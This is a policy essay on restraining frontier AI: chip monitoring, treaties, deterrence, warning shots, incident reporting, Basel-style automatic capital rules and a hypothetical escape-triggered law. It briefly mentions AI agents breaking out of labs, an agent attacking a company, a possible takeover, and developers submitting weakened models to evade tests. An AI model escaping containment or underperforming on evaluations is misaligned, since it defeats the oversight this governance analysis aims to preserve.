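Narrow bans work best, and are easiest to agree on, when they forbid things governments have little wish to do. Few leaders want software to decide whether to start a nuclear war, so a ban on that might need little checking. A ban on autonomous drones would be much harder to enforce, because a state could sign it, keep a person in control of its drones in peacetime, and remove that control with a software update once a war started.

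If governments monitored each other's chips, they would have a basis for limiting training, whether to slow development or only to require certain safety measures. A single large training run still needs tens of thousands of chips, so small amounts of cheating might not matter much. But Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave few formal records, and that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand. The strongest objection is again secrecy, because the United States would have to let foreigners examine its most advanced data centres, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open up while he thinks his country is ahead.

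In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a halt. As Barnett describes their plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, such as work on better ways to train models on scattered machines. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

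The restrictions on research are the hardest to check. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so rivals might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and interviews become much less useful as AI does more of the research. A halt also has to start before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because a country can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

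Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries should deter each other with threats if they can't rely on agreements. If one country tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. This arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, requires no treaty or inspectors. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this situation to some extent.

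The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, so a government would have to guess when its rival had gone too far. If it waited too long, sabotage might no longer work, so it would have the same reason to strike early as Fearon's declining state. The threat of sabotage would also encourage countries to hide or bury their data centres, making any later agreement harder to verify. Deterrence might still make leaders more cautious, but a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

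### Applying the five tests to agreements between states

An agreement to slow the development of the most capable AI would mainly need the United States, China and the few countries that supply chipmakers, far fewer than a climate treaty needs. But if either the United States or China refused, an agreement among the others would do little to end the race. By contrast, a regulator can still restrain nine companies if a tenth moves abroad.

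Whether anyone can observe compliance depends on what an agreement limits. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to see what they compute, what researchers discover or how officers make decisions. Countries could make some of this easier to check by developing chip monitors that reveal only violations, much as the missile sensor did. An independent organisation could operate the monitors, though each side would worry that the other had infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

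A country that wanted to lead in AI would struggle to replace what an agreement limits, because it would still need large numbers of advanced chips. But someone who only wanted a model good enough for a cyberattack could use an open-weight one from a country that hadn't signed.

International agreements burden the governments that write the rules more than constraints at any other layer do, because those governments must give up military options and some secrecy themselves. An agreement aimed mainly at others would be an exception. Washington and Beijing could keep their most capable models while cooperating to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals, which is close to the agenda Bessent suggested. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was partly a bargain of this kind. Smaller countries would have reason to complain, as they did about nuclear weapons, and such an agreement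 would do little to stop the United States and China from racing each other.

Almost any treaty will let countries leave, and the three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be far too short for AI. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after announcing its withdrawal from that treaty, which gave other governments time to negotiate. A country that already had the chips and engineers for a banned training run could finish it within three months. An AI treaty would therefore need a much longer notice period, and preferably monitors that kept restricting the chips until that period ended.

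## What can be put in place before a crisis?

An AI treaty and the chip monitors it would need could both take years to develop. Yet many people who want strict limits on AI expect little to happen until a warning shot makes governments more willing to act, and some are in effect waiting for one.

### Is it sensible to wait for a warning shot?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis is likely to come before rapid progress on AI governance. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty, and China won't let outsiders examine confidential model weights, so such progress may become possible only when governments find the consequences of inaction unacceptable. They think that crises usually produce rules of some kind, and that earlier preparation largely determines whether those rules are any good.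 They don't say that a crisis would be desirable or that anyone should wait for one.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to a cruder version that she often hears from her own side, that "we just have to hope for warning shots". In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls this callous, because preventing disasters is the whole point of the work, and she also thinks it is unreliable. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story.

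In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would be a sign of danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The Hugging Face intrusion met these conditions for only some people, so one observer saw more than half of an AI takeover and another saw a hoax. In reply to Elmore, a reader quoted the writer Gwern's explanation of why near misses are so easy to dismiss. Nothing very bad happens, so people can conclude either that they were lucky or that the danger was exaggerated.

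Another reader, Stefan Torges, defended the idea of policy windows but said that using one takes a lot of groundwork, so he and Elmore disagree less than it first seems. Elmore would focus on persuading the public beforehand, while Wilkinson and colleagues would focus on building institutions and drafting agreements. Both probably help, since past reformers did best when the cause of a disaster was clear and they had a text ready.

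A more pessimistic view is that no clear warning will come in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and companies may respond that the solution is a smarter one. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies could ask for permission to rush to build an AI that defends against pandemics. The supplement also notes that research on making viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after COVID-19, even though nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak.

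The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. OpenAI's agents broke out clumsily enough for people to notice and stop them, so some warning came before any catastrophe. But Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models by early December.

The event that prompts legislators to act might also have little to do with the most capable models. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said on a panel in Dublin that society has a very low tolerance for harm to children. A scandal about chatbots and teenagers could quickly lead to a strict law that might do nothing about agents that escape from a laboratory.

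### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Waiting is riskier if governments could lose the ability to act in the meantime. Barnett argues that they are losing it, and lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, grouped by how easy they would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Developments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Governments refuse to let rivals check their compliance |
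| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread so widely that governments can't find them all |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Someone publishes the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model |

The reversible developments can still do permanent damage because they can cause the irreversible ones. If the United States and China refuse inspections for three years, they can still agree to them in the fourth. But by then a company may have trained a dangerous model, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

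Barnett adds that governments won't know when they have waited too long. Nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, or exactly what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early, and recommends measures that he thinks cost relatively little:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips, and build location checks into new ones.
- Encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips.
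- Keep chipmaking concentrated by restricting exports of the tools.
- Pay for research on monitors that can tell training from ordinary use.
- Make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.
- Exchange information with China about the location of large data centres and the progress of internal models.

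None of these would stop a company from training a model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the most advanced AI development, so he has more reason than most to value the ability to impose one. But his argument only requires readers to think they might want a halt later.

His measures also burden some people more than others. A university that has to rent its computing power depends more on a few cloud companies. Those companies gain customers, so Stigler would have expected them to support the rule.

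A more serious objection is that a government can misuse the ability to restrain AI. A register of every large group of chips would help officials stop a dangerous training run, but it would also help them punish a company they dislike. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how, after the attacks of September 11, the US government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials had already wanted to and now had an excuse. *Will there be warning shots?* uses this example to show that people with a plan can turn a small disaster into a large change of policy. The example is also a good reason to be careful about which plans people prepare before a crisis.

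Barnett's list of 15 developments does not include a government abusing its control over AI. Such abuse might be just as hard to reverse, since emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Measures that collect information seem less open to abuse than powers to forbid, so it would be sensible to start with records and reports, and to create shutdown powers only if a court supervises them.

### Drafts, agencies and records

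Drafting a law or treaty in advance mostly takes the time of lawyers and officials. Chatham House gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced gases that damaged the ozone layer. The United States led work on a complete draft for phasing them down years before governments were ready to agree, and governments then adopted the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly in 2016. Chatham House recommends settling the main obligations and enforcement methods first, and writing the rest as separate modules so that negotiators can choose the ones that fit the crisis.

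A finished text is much less useful if only its drafters agree with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from Barnett's institute, already has numbered articles, and in the first each country promises not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. Diplomats could start from that wording, but no government has accepted the promise. Drafts of a federal AI law had a similar problem in 2026, because their supporters still disagreed about state laws. The most useful preparation may be to settle disputes like that before a crisis.

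Standing technical agencies cost money every year, even when there is no crisis. Several countries have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and have agreements with the main developers. Chatham House wants governments to give these institutes a formal role in emergencies and enough money to perform it. It also suggests teams of experts from allied countries, similar to those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. If an AI agent escaped, a minister could then consult people who already know the model and rely less on the company's account. But if an institute's access depends on an agreement with the company, the company could withdraw it when it has the most to hide.

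Mandatory incident reports would cause companies some embarrassment and perhaps some lawsuits, but legislators would learn about escaped agents from the developer instead of from journalists months later. Near misses are the most important incidents to report. Gwern notes that a large industrial accident usually follows many smaller faults that people got used to ignoring because they did no harm at the time. California's law leaves out many near misses. Chatham House suggests anonymous or combined reports as a temporary substitute if companies fear that full reports would help their competitors. These would still show patterns across the industry.

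Independent investigators need a legal right to see a company's logs and interview its staff. Companies would give up some secrecy, and a finding could be used against them in court, but people could agree sooner on what happened. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts NASA's engineers with AI developers, who can't trace a model's misbehaviour in such detail and mostly retrain the model until it misbehaves less often.

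An AI investigator might therefore never learn why an agent attacked a company, but could establish what the agent did, which safeguards were off, and when managers found out. In Elmore's hospital example, that might be enough to rule out the power cut and the software update within days.

Chip records would mostly require paperwork from sellers and data centres, plus spending on any location checks. If a later government decided to monitor large training runs, the records would show it where to send inspectors. They are the most urgent of these preparations because a government can hire investigators in any year but may never find chips sold before anyone kept records. The chip bills before Congress would help with exports but wouldn't produce a register of chips inside the United States.

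### Duties that start by themselves

Even a well-prepared government has to decide to act, and its opponents can delay that decision. Legislators can avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance on a duty that takes effect when a measurement gives a specified result. AI developers' safety frameworks already contain similar promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", but each company judges the result itself and can rewrite its promise.

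Bank regulators have a stronger version. After the 2008 financial crisis, they agreed that banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide should hold extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how they identify those banks. Regulators score each bank in five categories: size, activity across borders, connections to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, and complexity. A bank with 3% of the total in a category gets 300 points, and its final score is the average of the five.

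A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, which the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets out as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 250 for connections, 400 for being hard to replace and 100 for complexity. Its average is 250, so it needs 1.5% in extra capital. If it then buys enough complex assets to raise its complexity score to 500, its average rises to 330 and it needs 2%. The requirement rises without a vote in the legislature, and the bank knows what the increase will be before it buys the assets.

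The system moves banks in both directions. In November 2026, the capital buffer rose from 1.5% to 2% for BNP Paribas and fell from 1.5% to 1% for Japan's MUFG (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). No bank is in the top group, which regulators keep partly to discourage banks from growing into it.

Under the Basel Committee's rules, regulators can override a bank's score only in exceptional cases. A country that wants an easier rule for its own bank needs a stronger justification than one that wants a stricter rule. The same requirement would be useful in an AI agreement, because American officials might be tempted to be lenient with OpenAI, and Chinese officials with their own developers. The committee also measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. That approach would suit AI, since nobody can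 estimate the chance of a catastrophe very well.

Other features would need changing for AI. The new requirements take effect in January 2028, about two years after the date of the balance sheets they are based on. A developer that releases a new model every 90 days would release about eight in that time. The scores are also shares of a total, so they would not change if every bank doubled in size. Such scores could show which AI companies are the largest, but they would miss a danger that grew at all of them together. An AI trigger would also need a fixed measure, such as a model's results on a test.

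Banks also manipulate their scores. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. The extra capital rules began to apply in 2016 and used year-end balance sheets. Before then, banks just below a threshold behaved much like the rest. Afterwards, they cut their holdings of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) much more sharply at the end of each year than other banks did. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rules caused a yearly dip of around €30 trillion in the face value of these contracts, or 3% to 5% of the world total.

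The Basel Committee has proposed using averages over the whole year, so that banks would gain much less from a brief dip. An AI company could try to evade rules in similar ways, by stopping a training run just below a threshold and continuing it later as a "new" project, or by submitting a weakened model for testing. Regulators could add up all the computing power that went into a model and test it at unannounced times.

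### What makes a limit easier to accept

Companies and governments accept a limit more readily if they know how it could end or know that it also binds their rivals. Each concession also weakens the limit.

Reciprocity means that a country is bound only while its rivals are. This removes the fear of falling behind rivals that are not bound, but it also lets any important participant release all the others. A government looking for a way out can easily accuse a rival of cheating.

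An expiry date reassures people who think the danger is exaggerated, because they have to accept the limit for only a few years. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it also lets everyone know when to lobby. If developers expect a limit on training to lapse, they can spend the last year buying chips and preparing to race the day after.

A review clause lets the parties correct mistakes without starting again. The Basel Committee, for example, reviews its scoring method every three years. But each review also gives opponents another chance to weaken the rules, so it matters a lot who conducts it. Finke suggests that a limit on training compute should last five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax it. If the countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country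 that wanted the limit to end could therefore benefit from refusing to agree to any conditions.

It is also hard to say what the organisation should look for. A long period without AI accidents is an unreliable sign because, as Finke notes, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. Safe behaviour from today's models is also weak evidence that much more powerful models would behave safely.

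An exit clause lets a country leave an agreement after giving notice. It may get more countries to join, and a country that can leave legally has less reason to cheat. However, it also makes the agreement less permanent. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, the members could respond in time.

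That is much shorter than the notice needed to stop a member from leaving and quickly training a banned model. The right length depends on which danger is greater, and Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Negotiators could also set two periods, a short one for when most members agree that an outsider is catching up and a long one otherwise. Another useful restriction, from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, prevents a country from completing its withdrawal while it is at war, when leaders would be most tempted to leave.

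### A law that waits for a trigger

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that has no effect on developers until a model breaks out of a sealed test network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. The government's testing centre runs the test. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must stop using it for AI research for 90 days and let inspectors in, though a judge can suspend the order within a week. Companies that doubt their models will ever reach the threshold have little reason to fight the law, and those that are worried know what to expect.

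The company's lawyers might dispute the trigger by arguing that the test network had an unrealistic weakness, that the testers gave the model hints, or that the result was due to chance. If each attempt is independent, a model with a true escape rate of 20% will reach the threshold in about 32% of tests, and one with a true rate of 40% will stay below it in about 17%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, both figures fall to between 1% and 2%. Congress could therefore require a larger test, publish the rules beforehand, and keep the order in force during an appeal unless the judge suspends it.

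Congress might also repeal the law before it takes effect. Nobody can point to a disaster that a dormant law has prevented, and companies will lobby hardest when their models approach the threshold. If the chance of repeal or postponement is 10% each year, the law has a 59% chance of lasting five years unchanged. The EU's delays show that even a law with fixed dates can be postponed. Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing a law, but it could make companies want to keep it, for example by protecting those that comply from some lawsuits. Victims of AI accidents would then have to bear some of their losses themselves.

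A less visible way for a law to fail is that nobody runs the test. If an agency seems to be waiting for something to happen, its budget is easy to cut, and without testers the trigger can't work, however dangerous a model becomes. Congress could fund the centre through fees on developers and have it routinely test every frontier model. Congress could also make the 90-day restriction start automatically if the centre missed a deadline, but then a staff shortage would delay safe models too. A better fallback would be to let a licensed outside evaluator run the same test, as long as the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.
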